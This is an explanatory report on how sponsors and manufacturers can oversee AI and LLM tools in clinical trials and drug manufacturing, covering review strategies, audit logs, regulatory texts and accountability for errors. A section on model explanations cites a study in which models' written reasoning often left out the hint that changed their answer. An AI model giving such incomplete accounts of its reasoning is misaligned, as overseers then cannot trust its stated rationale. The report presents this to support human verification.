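A proposed European annex on AI treats the reviewer as part of the process that needs monitoring. It would be added to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which cover making drugs, not testing them in trials. The European Medicines Agency's inspectors drafted it with PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4* (2025).

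The July 2025 draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI models in critical manufacturing applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must not change during use and must always give the same output for the same input. LLMs and other generative AI "should not be used in critical GMP applications". For less critical work, qualified people should be responsible for making sure the outputs suit their purpose.

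The draft allows a manufacturer to test a model less if a person makes the decision with the model's help. In return, the manufacturer has to define that person's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process", and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk and how well the manufacturer has tested the model, the person may have to review every output. The model may also label very uncertain cases "undecided", and those cases could then go to a person.

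A manufacturer that has barely tested its model can't tell how many outputs will still be wrong after the check, however closely it monitors the reviewer. If a reviewer catches 70% of the model's errors, 0.6% of outputs remain wrong when the model is wrong 2% of the time, but 3% do when it is wrong 10% of the time.

The model should also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A manufacturer therefore has to know how often its staff make mistakes now, and Drapeau says most organisations have never measured this. He also doubts that "undecided" labels would work for LLMs, which can be wrong while assigning a high probability to their words. He suggests testing whether a particular person can do a particular task with a particular version of a system, and repeating the test when the person, task or version changes.

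Checking outputs one by one can also miss a pattern. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client's AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing problems, and the quality team found each rating plausible and approved it. A later review found that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high risk. It had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and looked for words such as "sterile", but the site it was rating did packaging.

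A sponsor could look for the same pattern among hospitals. If one in ten adverse events is serious overall, but an AI tool labels none of the 60 from one hospital as serious, chance alone would produce that result less than one time in 500. The sponsor should then have someone read the original reports.

The rule on LLMs may change. The draft received about 1,300 comments, and EMA (2026) told industry representatives in February that it expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. Many respondents wanted controls based on risk instead of a ban, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026). The agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to get expert advice on possible safeguards. One question on the workshop's web page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, is whether "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient" for some critical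 decisions. The annex was still a draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online.

### How much people should check

Some people want a person to check every output, because no one knows in advance which ones are wrong. An invented dose in an LLM's output can be worded as confidently as a correct one, and a random sample will probably miss a rare error. Even if 99% of labels are right, a wrong one can still harm a participant.

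Checking every output takes a long time and still leaves errors. At one minute each, the 120,000 values in the blood-pressure trial would take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. If 1% were wrong and the reviewer caught 80% of the errors, 240 would remain. Checking every output makes most sense when there are few of them and a mistake could be serious, as with the trial's serious adverse events.

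Others argue that checking should follow risk, as ICH and FDA propose, because reviewers' time is limited. Suppose the sponsor can pay for 6,000 checks, 2,000 of the 120,000 values determine the main result or a participant's safety, and 20 of those 2,000 (1%) are wrong. A reviewer who picked 6,000 values at random would see about one of the 20 errors. If she started with the 2,000 important values and caught 80% of the errors, she would correct 16 and have 4,000 checks left for the rest.

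This approach fails if the risk rating is wrong. If Bhandari's client had checked only high-risk ratings, it would never have looked at the packaging site. A sponsor should therefore also check a random sample of low-risk outputs, and should not rely on the tool alone to classify outputs as low-risk.

A third group would let a well-tested tool work alone and have people audit it, because human review can make good output worse. In the meal experiment, the simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75% of the questions, but people who used its suggestions were right in only 57% at best. These were volunteers on an unfamiliar task, but the experienced reviewers who tested Octozi also seem to have dismissed some of its correct flags. A check in name only can also create false confidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode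 a person's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

The case for letting a tool work alone depends on tests that match how it will be used. The tool at the packaging site might have passed every test at the sterile site. An audit finds errors only after the tool has acted. That may be acceptable if the tool only sorts a data manager's queries, because he can still reach the ones it placed last. It would not be acceptable for FDA's drug A, where a participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction before anyone audited the decision. According to Mondaq's *AI-Generated RWE*, Canada's Drug Agency, which assesses evidence on treatments in use, expects manufacturers both to keep qualified people involved throughout and to show that AI data extraction is reliable.

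Checking according to risk has the strongest case of the three for most trial work, provided that people check all of the most consequential outputs and a random sample of the others. The sponsor still has to make sure that reviewers correct more errors than they add. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of the errors and wrongly changes a share *a* of the correct outputs reduces the total number of errors only if the tool's error rate is above *a*/(*a* + *d*). If she catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs, the break-even error rate is about 1.6%. Below that rate, she adds more errors than she corrects, though her review could still be worthwhile if the errors she corrects are more serious than the ones she adds. Requiring her to cite the source for every change should reduce the number of errors she adds.

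## Records that let a result be explained later

Suppose an inspector visits the sponsor two years after the blood-pressure trial ended. She notices that one participant's reading changed from 184 to 148 and asks why. The data manager who queried the reading has left the company, and the vendor has replaced the model that flagged it. The sponsor can explain the change only if its systems and staff recorded the steps at the time.

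The inspector needs to find out what the original entry was, who or what questioned it, what information they had, who made the decision and which source supports the final value. FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) says she may request all the records and data needed to "reconstruct a clinical investigation". Readers of a systematic review have similar questions but usually have only what the authors chose to publish.

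### What the rules require

The rules rely on metadata, the information that gives a value its context. For a blood pressure of 148, this includes the unit, the visit, who entered the value and when. Losing metadata can make the data unusable, according to EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023).

An audit trail is the part of the metadata that records what people and systems did. Under the European Medicines Agency text of the ICH guideline, it should cover the initial entry and every change, with who made it, when and, where applicable, why. Part 11, the US regulation on electronic records, requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails. Under eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, changes must not hide earlier information, and organisations must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record. FDA adds that the trail must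 include the old and new values, and recommends a searchable, sortable format. However, the agency has said since 2003 that it will use discretion in enforcing some of Part 11, including the audit trail requirements.

Audit trails mainly record changes to data, but many decisions about AI outputs change nothing. If the data manager dismisses a correct flag, the wrong reading stays in the database with the same recorded history as a reading no one questioned. ICH's guideline covers this better than Part 11 does because it calls for systems to record "workflow actions" as well as entries and changes. In a related example from FDA, when an automatic check prompts someone to correct a value, the trail should include the original value, the correction, and the fact that the check prompted it. A sponsor could treat AI flags the same way and also record the ones that people dismissed.

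The texts differ on whether anyone must review the audit trail. ICH expects a planned review whose extent depends on risk and changes with experience during the trial. EMA expects the review to focus on critical data and to be ongoing unless the sponsor can justify otherwise. FDA says only that periodic review "may be helpful" and leaves the decision to a risk assessment.

None of these rules was written with LLMs in mind. Part 11 dates from 1997, and neither ICH's section on data governance nor FDA's answers on audit trails mentions AI. EMA's guideline lists AI in its scope, for uses such as determining eligibility, coding events and handling queries, but it applies only its general expectations to AI and leaves anything more specific to a possible future annex. EMA's public consultation on it closed in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared.

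These texts therefore contain no instruction for sponsors to keep prompts, the instructions and data that a person or program gives an LLM. But the general rules support keeping them. EMA expects data to be attributable to the person or system that generated them, and a tool's name does not identify the system if its model and instructions changed during the trial.

### One complete log entry

The table shows a log entry for the mistyped reading, with a reason for keeping each field. All the details are invented.

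| Field | Entry | Why keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Participant 07-012, visit 4, systolic pressure, entered as 184 | Links the log to one value in the database |
| Tool and model version | QueryAid 2.3, using the model version of 11 March 2026 | Identifies which test results apply |
| Date and time of the run | 14 May 2026, 09:12 UTC | Puts the steps in order |
| Instructions | Prompt version 4: "Compare the new reading with the participant's other data. Flag it if it is probably an error and give a reason. Do not suggest a replacement." | Different wording can produce a different output |
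| Settings | Temperature 0 (least randomness in the choice of words); no web access | Affect how much outputs vary and what the model can look up |
| Exact input | Systolic pressure at visits 1 to 4: 151, 147, 149, 184. Missed doses: none. Symptoms: none | Establishes what information the model had |
| Raw output | "Flag. 184 is 35 above the average of the earlier readings, with no missed doses or symptoms." | Preserves the output before anyone edits it |
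| Reviewer | Data manager, account DM04, 14 May, 10:03 UTC | Identifies whom to ask |
| Decision and reason | Sent the query "Please check the systolic pressure at visit 4 against the source." Reason: "No new medicine that would explain a rise." | Separates the person's judgement from the model's |
| Final value | 148, entered by the hospital coordinator, account H07-2, 15 May, 13:20 UTC. Reason: "Copying error" | Connects the AI output to the data in the analysis |
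| Source | Nurse's entry in the hospital record, 12 May 2026 | Lets someone verify the value without using the tool |

The inspector might first ask whether the AI tool changed the reading. It did not, because its raw output contains only a flag, and the change was made from the coordinator's account the next day. The query did not suggest 148 either, so the coordinator must have got the number elsewhere.

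She might also ask whether the tool had any information showing that the participant was taking the drug. The input contains no treatment code, and the model had no web access, so nothing in the entry could have revealed it. To find out whether the data manager knew which treatment the participant was taking, she would need the sponsor's records of who had access to the treatment codes.

If she asks how the sponsor knows that 148 is correct, she can follow the log to the nurse's entry. If the entry is 148, she has verified the value without trusting the model, the data manager or the coordinator. If it is 184, the coordinator changed a correct value to one the source doesn't support.

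The inspector may find another participant with a reading of 138 in the database and 148 in the hospital record, and ask why the tool did not flag it. The sponsor can answer only if it also logged the values that the tool passed, because otherwise the sponsor can't show that the tool examined the reading.

### Repeating a run and reconstructing it

The inspector got all of these answers by reconstructing what had happened from records, without needing to run the model again. Repeating a run means giving the same model the same input and comparing the outputs, which is much harder with an LLM than with an ordinary statistics program.

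Most tools choose each word partly at random from those the LLM rates as likely. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this randomness, but small rounding differences on the vendor's computers can still change a word, and sometimes the answer.

Suppose the model flags the reading of 184 in 70% of runs. If the inspector repeats the run once, there is a 30% chance that the model won't flag the reading, even though the log is accurate. Running the model 20 times would help her judge the tool by giving her a rough idea of its consistency, which the sponsor should have tested before the trial. But only the stored output can establish what the data manager saw on 14 May.

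Repeating a run may also be impossible because the vendor has retired the model. EU law requires sponsors to keep a trial's master file for at least 25 years after the trial ends, and few vendors are likely to keep a commercial model running that long. A sponsor relying on rerunning the model to explain its results would probably lose that option for most of that period.

The log can disappear along with the model if the sponsor leaves it in the vendor's system. FDA expects the sponsor to obtain the metadata when a contract for a hosted system ends, and to be able to link them to each value. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Common deviations related to data-handling, etc. in investigator-initiated trials* states that data and metadata must remain available after the database is decommissioned. A sponsor should therefore export prompts and outputs in a format readable without the vendor's software,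 and check that the export opens before cancelling the contract. If a coordinator used her own chatbot account, the only copy of the prompts and outputs may be in that account, which the sponsor and hospital can't open.

Vendors can also change a model during the trial. Some offer a model name that always points to the newest version, so the tool's behaviour can change without any action by the sponsor. ICH expects the responsible party to validate system changes according to risk, and FDA expects all of them to be documented, but a sponsor can't validate or document a change it doesn't know about.

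It is safer to use a dated model version where the vendor offers one, and to run a fixed set of test cases at regular intervals. A set of 200 readings with known answers would reveal a large change in behaviour, but probably not a change that affected only one reading in 1,000, because there would be about an 82% chance that none of the 200 was affected.

In a notice to sponsors, EMA allows them to rely on a vendor's test documentation if they have assessed the vendor's work as adequate, though they may have to do more testing themselves. Sponsors usually should do more testing of an LLM, because the vendor won't have tested it with their prompt and data.

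### Patient data in the log

A log that contains the exact input also contains any patient data in the prompt. The entry above holds only a participant code and a few values, but a tool that searches hospital records for eligible patients may receive pages of free text with names, addresses and diagnoses. Most of those patients will never join the trial, so a complete log would contain confidential information about people who never agreed to take part.

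Removing the text would protect the patients, but then no one could establish what text the model was given. As a reasonable compromise, the hospital could keep the full log, since it already holds the records, and send the sponsor only the participant code, the output and a reference to the exact version of the record. The reference is useful only if the hospital's system keeps old versions. Otherwise an inspector could open the record and find a note about a stroke, which a physician added a month after the model processed the record.

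The vendor may also hold a copy of the prompt. EMA points out that sending EU participants' personal data to another country must comply with EU data protection law, so the sponsor or hospital needs to know where the vendor processes prompts and how long it keeps them.

ICH allows changes to audit trails only in rare circumstances. For example, a participant's name that was included by accident may be removed, as long as a record of the change and the reason for it remains. The working group added this example to the final version, according to *Data Governance*, a 2025 presentation by Bregnhøj, a Danish regulator who belonged to the group.

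The AI log can also reveal who received the drug, because it stores any output that mentions the treatment. EMA warns about the same problem in ordinary audit trails, so a sponsor should restrict access to the log as carefully as it restricts access to the treatment codes.

### More entries than anyone can read

If the AI tool in the blood-pressure trial examines all 120,000 values, it will produce one entry for each. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take 1,000 hours, so the sponsor can review only a selection. It still has a reason to keep them all, because no one knows in advance which entry an inspector will ask about.

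The rules allow this, since both ICH and EMA tie the extent of the review to risk. FDA also says that an audit trail need not include every keystroke, only deliberate actions such as saving or submitting. For an AI-assisted step, that would mean recording the prompt someone sent, but not the drafts they deleted before sending it.

Software can search an audit trail for patterns that people would miss by reading single entries. EMA expects sponsors to be able to export the whole audit trail in a form that supports this, and suggests looking for data entered at unexpected hours. A sponsor could also compare how often each data manager dismisses flags. If one manager dismisses 20% of flags in the morning and 70% after 5 p.m., someone should recheck the evening decisions.

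An unusual pattern is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the checking was poor. For example, a data manager may save the doubtful flags for the evening, when the office is quiet.

### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

The raw output in the log includes a reason: the reading is 35 above the average, and the participant has no symptoms or missed doses. The reason is accurate and sensible, but the model may have reached its answer in another way. For example, it might flag any reading above 180 and produce a suitable explanation each time.

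In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, it appeared in the written reasoning 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1. In the other cases, a reader would not have learned from the reasoning what had changed the answer.

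Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may give more complete explanations. The questions were artificial, so the percentages do not indicate how often a tool for trial data gives a misleading reason. The results still show that a detailed, plausible rationale can leave out the factor that decided the answer.

The sponsor can test a stated reason by changing the input. If the model still flags participant 184 after the sponsor changes the input to show that they missed every dose that week, the absence of missed doses probably did not matter much. A few such tests show which information affects the output, though they do not fully explain how the model works.

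The log should therefore keep the model's rationale as part of the output, but the sponsor should not use that rationale to explain the final value. The final value is 148 because the nurse recorded 148, whatever led the model to flag the reading. A judgement that no source can settle, such as whether the drug caused a rash, is harder to explain. The physician has to explain it in her own words and include the facts she relied on.

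### What an approval proves

A log entry that reads "Approved, DM04, 10:03" proves that someone using that account clicked "Approve" at 10:03. If staff never share passwords, it is also good evidence that the data manager assigned to the account did it, which is one reason FDA wants people to work only under their own accounts. Part 11 also requires written policies that hold people accountable for actions taken under their electronic signatures. Neither measure produces evidence that the data manager compared the output with anything.

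EMA treats an investigator's signature as documented confirmation that the data are accurate and complete. But it says that a single signature just before database lock will rarely be enough, and that signing data in batches undermines "timely and thorough data review". An audit trail can show that an investigator signed for all 6,000 values from her hospital at 5:02 p.m. on one day, but not whether she had spent the previous week checking them.

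Values that a tool has already filled in create a similar problem. If a coordinator leaves an AI-extracted value unchanged in the case report form, the audit trail is the same whether she checked it against the hospital record or never looked at it. According to EMA's guideline, forms should not have prefilled fields, except for those that staff can't edit and that the system derives from data already entered, such as body surface area. An AI tool that fills in a form for a coordinator to accept is hard to reconcile with this, although the guideline does allow data transfers from other systems. A sponsor that wants to use such a tool should get the regulator's view first.

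Along with a reviewer's approval, sponsors can keep a record of how long she spent on the review, how often she corrected the output, and the reasons she gave.

Recorded review time is most useful as evidence when it is too short for a proper check. If a reviewer approves 60 adverse event labels in four minutes, she has spent four seconds on each, too little to open and read the original reports. But she may have read the reports on paper and entered her decisions afterwards. A long review time is even weaker evidence of a careful check, because she may have answered the phone with the page open. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people spent almost exactly as long on wrong values as on correct ones. Reviewers who know that their employer measures time can also wait before they click.

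A sponsor cannot interpret a correction rate without knowing how often the tool is wrong. If a reviewer corrects 2% of the outputs, the tool may be wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer may catch every error, or the tool may be wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer may catch a fifth of the errors. The rate will fall if the tool improves, but also if the reviewer stops checking.

The sponsor can resolve part of this by verifying a sample to estimate the tool's error rate. Suppose the tool gets 2% of labels wrong and a reviewer has approved 500 labels without correcting any. A reviewer who caught 80% of errors would be expected to correct about eight, and her chance of finding none would be less than one in 1,000. Either she isn't checking properly or these labels were unusually good.

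A high correction rate can mislead too. The physicians who edited AI-drafted replies to patients sometimes left the error in place, and a reviewer may replace correct terms with ones she prefers. If the sponsor sets a target for corrections, it will probably get more edits that don't fix errors. The log should separate changes of fact from changes of wording. Only planted errors or an independent check can establish what share of the errors a reviewer catches.

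A recorded reason is useful evidence of checking if it contains something the reviewer could have learned only by checking. In the log entry, the data manager wrote that no new medicine would explain the rise. The AI tool's input and output did not mention new medicines, so he probably looked at the medication list. "Agree with AI", or a reason selected from a menu with one option already filled in, would not have been evidence that he did.

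People can also write reasons after deciding, copy them between entries, or have an LLM write them. A sponsor could look for identical wording, but identical reasons are sometimes correct because several flags can all be copying errors. Requiring a full sentence for each of 2,268 flags would take many hours and encourage people to paste the same one. It makes more sense to require specific reasons for decisions that affect safety or the main result.

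The order of events can be stronger evidence than any of these. If the software hides the AI's value until the coordinator enters her own, the log can show that she entered 148 at 1:18 p.m. and saw the AI's 148 at 1:19. If she could not see the AI's value anywhere else, she probably read the source to get the same number. The log does not show whether she read the rest of the visit record, where the nurse might have written that the cuff was too small.

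## Who answers when a check fails

Suppose the inspector finds a wrong dizziness count in the blood-pressure trial's report, and the log shows which physician approved it. A drug regulator would hold the sponsor responsible, while a journal that had published the number would ask the authors to account for it. A university investigating one of its researchers would have to establish what she knew before calling the mistake misconduct.

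### FDA's warning to a drug manufacturer

On 2 April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to the owner of a small Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. The letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), has a section on inappropriate use of AI. According to the trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist, the letter may be the first enforcement action to name AI misuse as a manufacturing violation.

The company had told FDA's inspectors that it used AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA replied that the company had to review these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with manufacturing rules. By not doing so, the company violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting such documents.

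The inspectors also found that the company had distributed drugs without validating its process, that is, showing that it reliably produces what it should. The company said it hadn't known about this requirement because the AI agent's output never included it. As with other omissions, someone had to start from the requirements to notice the gap.

If the company resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This seems to rule out checking only a sample. FDA does not specify how the person should check each output.

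The company had many other problems. The inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility. The company had released drugs without testing them for microbes, had not properly tested its ingredients, and was selling unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes. An article in Quality Digest argues that everything about AI in the letter is "downstream" of such failures. This is plausible, since a working quality unit would probably have noticed the missing validation regardless of who wrote the procedures. An attorney interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter doesn't mean that the FDA is against AI.

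The regulation that FDA cited covers manufacturing, and ICH's guideline for trials does not require a quality unit to clear every document. An inspector who found a similar failure in a trial would instead rely on the duties that sponsors and investigators still have when they use a tool. But FDA would probably respond to a similar excuse in a trial as it did to the company's. If an investigator enrolled an ineligible patient because a chatbot had left out an exclusion criterion, FDA would be unlikely to excuse her.

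### Papers with invented references

Researchers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University searched articles indexed in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for references to papers that don't exist. About one in 277 articles from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained at least one such reference, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The group used AI to separate invented references from badly formatted ones, so the counts depend partly on how well that tool worked.

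At the time of the audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The rate of invented references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which matters because clinical guideline writers often rely on reviews.

In May 2026, the Journal of Medical Ethics retracted a paper on AI in the pharmaceutical industry. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the journal explained in its notice that the author had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and had not verified the references before submission. The sole author was a high school student. The journal also found that the peer review had been manipulated, so that check had failed too.

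That paper was about ethics, but clinical papers have had similar problems. A psychologist acknowledged that an article she had written alone on ileostomy, a bowel operation, contained false references. She told Retraction Watch that she had accidentally submitted the wrong draft, and that she had used AI among other tools while writing. Even a thorough check of the references doesn't help if the author then submits a different file, so authors should run the final check on the file they are about to submit.

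Tangermann reports in *New England Journal of Medicine Retracts Paper* that the journal retracted a paper by two researchers in Beijing because of an AI-manipulated image of a patient's insides. Someone had to compare the published image with the original to find the problem, because checking the text against its sources would not have revealed it.

Journals can hold authors responsible for an error without proving that an LLM was involved. Retraction Watch's *Medical journal publishes a letter on AI with a fake reference* reports that after the journal retracted the letter, the corresponding author's hospital said no one had used AI beyond what the publisher allowed. Under ICMJE's criteria, the authors must answer for the fake reference however it was produced.

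Holding anyone responsible is harder when an author also runs the journal. In one case, the last author of a paper with a fabricated reference was the journal's editor-in-chief, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article*. The journal added a note promising an investigation. Readers could trust the result more if someone other than the editor-in-chief decided what to do.

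### When failing to check is misconduct

A retraction corrects the literature, but it does not establish that anyone committed misconduct. The main US rule on misconduct in biomedical research is 42 CFR Part 93. It applies to research funded by the Public Health Service, a group of federal agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The blood-pressure trial would fall outside the rule if the company paid for everything itself. The revised version, which the US health department (HHS) published in the notice *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), applies to allegations that institutions have received since 1 January 2026.

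Misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. To find a researcher guilty, an institution must show that she more likely than not departed significantly from accepted practice, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

The revision defined recklessness for the first time, as "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". An earlier proposal would have covered people who acted "without proper caution despite a known risk", according to Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*. A researcher in a hurry who checks 10 of the 60 references in an AI tool's output, and finds all 10 genuine, wasn't indifferent to the risk, though she may not have been cautious enough under the earlier wording.

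The department's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) explained the definition in its *Guidance on State of Mind* (May 2026). According to the guidance, someone must have known that there was a risk "under the particular circumstances". It is not enough to show that they departed from accepted practice or should have taken more care.

Suppose three researchers each publish an NIH-funded systematic review that includes invented studies from an LLM:

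- The first thought the tool copied its references from a database. She was careless, but she did not know about the risk.
- The second found two invented studies among the first ten she checked, deleted them and submitted the other 50 unchecked. She knew about the risk in this very draft and ignored it, so her conduct comes closest to recklessness.
- The third had heard in a training course that LLMs invent references, but had never seen her own tool do it. ORI's guidance does not settle whether general knowledge of this kind is enough.

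Recklessness is therefore harder to prove against researchers who learn less about their tools. An institution can reduce this advantage by telling everyone who uses a tool what errors the tool has made, so they can't claim they didn't know.

Whether an invented reference counts as fabrication also depends on what it was for. Fabrication concerns data or results, so an invented reference may not count if it only supports a remark in the introduction. ORI published separate guidance on generative AI in August 2026, and Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, a consulting firm's account, says an invented reference could count in a literature review, where the references are part of the data. NIH (2026) warns more broadly that presenting non-existent references "overtly as real" could constitute data fabrication. Systematic reviewers therefore have more reason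 to worry about an unchecked reference than people reporting a trial do.

Investigators can use emails, file metadata and earlier versions of a manuscript to work out what a researcher knew. They should not rely on AI detectors alone, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *ORI’s Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence Released*. A researcher who claims honest error has to prove it, so a log of her checks could protect her. Disclosing AI use may help her defence, but Ankura notes that it does not rule out a finding of misconduct.

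The definition could also apply to a senior researcher who publishes someone else's AI-assisted draft. When the department proposed the revision, several commenters asked for examples that would distinguish "careless" from "reckless" supervision. The department changed the definition in response, but the two are still hard to tell apart. A supervisor who had seen invented studies in a student's earlier drafts would have a much weaker defense than one who had no reason to suspect any.

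### After someone finds an error

Stopping the tool does not remove the errors it has already made. When FDA wrote to Purolea, the company had stopped production, but some of its drugs were still on sale and had not expired. FDA asked how the company would verify those drugs, and told it to confirm that it would act quickly if it learned of a problem, such as by notifying customers or recalling products.

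Suppose a monitor in the blood-pressure trial notices that an AI tool labelled a fainting episode as non-serious although the participant spent two nights in hospital. The sponsor should stop using the tool for these labels, have people label new events, and save the logs and the exact model version before anyone updates the software. If the event requires a quick report to regulators, the sponsor should send the report without waiting to learn how many other labels are wrong.

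Next, the sponsor has to trace everything the error may have affected. In the log, the sponsor finds 600 events that the tool labelled using the same model and prompt (the number is invented). The sponsor also has to find out which documents used those labels, such as safety reports, tables and summaries for the ethics committee. If the log does not record which prompt the tool used, the sponsor has to treat every label from the tool as suspect.

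Safety specialists then relabel the 600 events from the original reports, without seeing the tool's answers. At five minutes each, this takes one person 50 hours. They can start with reports that mention a hospital, but they should cover the rest too, since the tool may have made other kinds of mistakes.

The tool labelled 12 serious events as non-serious. Each occurred in a different participant, none of whom had another serious event, and 9 of the 12 were taking the drug. Someone outside the trial team compares the treatment groups so that the team stays blinded.

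| Participants with a serious event | Drug (200) | Placebo (200) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recheck | 14 (7.0%) | 12 (6.0%) | 1 percentage point |
| After the recheck | 23 (11.5%) | 15 (7.5%) | 4 percentage points |

The new difference could still be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in the drug's favour to 10 points against it, but the drug looks less safe than it did. The tool got only 2% of the labels wrong, within the limit the company had set. The errors changed the comparison because most of them were in one group, so the sponsor has to estimate their effect on the result as well as count them.

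Sometimes no one can recheck an output, for example because a hospital has lost the record. The sponsor can then recalculate the result under the worst plausible assumption, such as that all the doubtful events were serious among patients on the drug and none were among patients on placebo. If the conclusion stays the same, it does not depend much on the missing records.

Systematic reviewers can do something similar by removing an invented study, adding any study the tool wrongly rejected, and combining the results again. Topaz's group recommends that publishers screen their published papers and issue corrections or retractions when fake references compromise the conclusions, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

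The sponsor should correct the labels, keep the old ones on record, and tell everyone who relied on them, which in this trial means the regulators, the investigators and the ethics committee. Participants should hear too if the new figures might affect their willingness to continue. If a paper has already appeared, its authors need to contact the journal. HHS allows a US institution to alert journal editors to data that may be inaccurate while a misconduct case is pending.

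The sponsor should also tell the tool's vendor about the failure, since other trials may be using the same version. Before switching the tool back on, the sponsor can test the corrected version on the 600 verified events. It should add events the vendor has not seen, because the vendor could adjust the tool to pass on those 600 without fixing the underlying fault.

### Whether it is fair to blame the reviewer

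A physician had approved all 12 wrong labels. The sponsor could decide that she was careless, retrain her and close the case. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because that person takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make a flawed tool seem acceptable even when people cannot oversee it properly.

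Research on how people check AI output supports part of this objection. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when an LLM gave them wrong advice. Even a good reviewer will usually miss something. If she has an 80% chance of catching each error and the output contains 10, the chance that she misses at least one is 89%. If she has a 95% chance of catching each error, the chance that she misses at least one is still 40%. A sponsor that treats any missed error as carelessness will therefore blame most of its good reviewers.

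Institutional rules also tend to make individuals responsible. Ganguly, Johri and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence for academic research*, studied the guidance that US universities give researchers on generative AI and found that it places the burden of compliance on the individual researcher. The study covers only what the guidance says, so it doesn't show whether universities have punished people unfairly.

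Defenders of clear accountability reply that an organisation has little reason to pay for proper checks if no one has to answer for mistakes. FDA's letter to Purolea fits this argument. In it, the agency threatens the company with seizure of its products, an injunction and delays to new approvals. An owner who faces those consequences has a good reason to hire someone competent to read what the AI agents write. But one letter can't show that companies respond by spending more on checking. The experiments on accountability had mixed results, and they don't show it either, because none of the participants controlled a budget.

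The reply is convincing only if the people who decide how much time and money to spend on checking are also accountable. Otherwise, a sponsor could name a physician as the reviewer, give her half the time she needs to check a report, have her sign it, and blame her for an error in the half she never read. If the manager who set the deadline is also accountable for the error, he has a reason to give the next reviewer more time.

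Before blaming a reviewer, the sponsor should find out whether she had enough time, access to the sources and the authority to reject the output. It should also consider whether people usually catch that kind of error. A physician who had two weeks and signed without opening the table of side effects deserves more of the blame than one who compared every number but missed a misapplied definition, an error that most of Beck's participants also missed.

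These questions are easier to answer if the sponsor has decided beforehand what a proper check involves. Spector-Bagdady's *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* argues for setting standards for AI use in advance, partly because it is hard to establish afterwards what went wrong and what people intended. For the adverse event labels, the sponsor could specify before the trial that the physician must read the original report for each label, and could set how many labels she reviews in a day. She would then have to explain why she skipped any reports, but if she followed the plan and the 12 errors still got through, the person who approved the plan would have to explain the failure.
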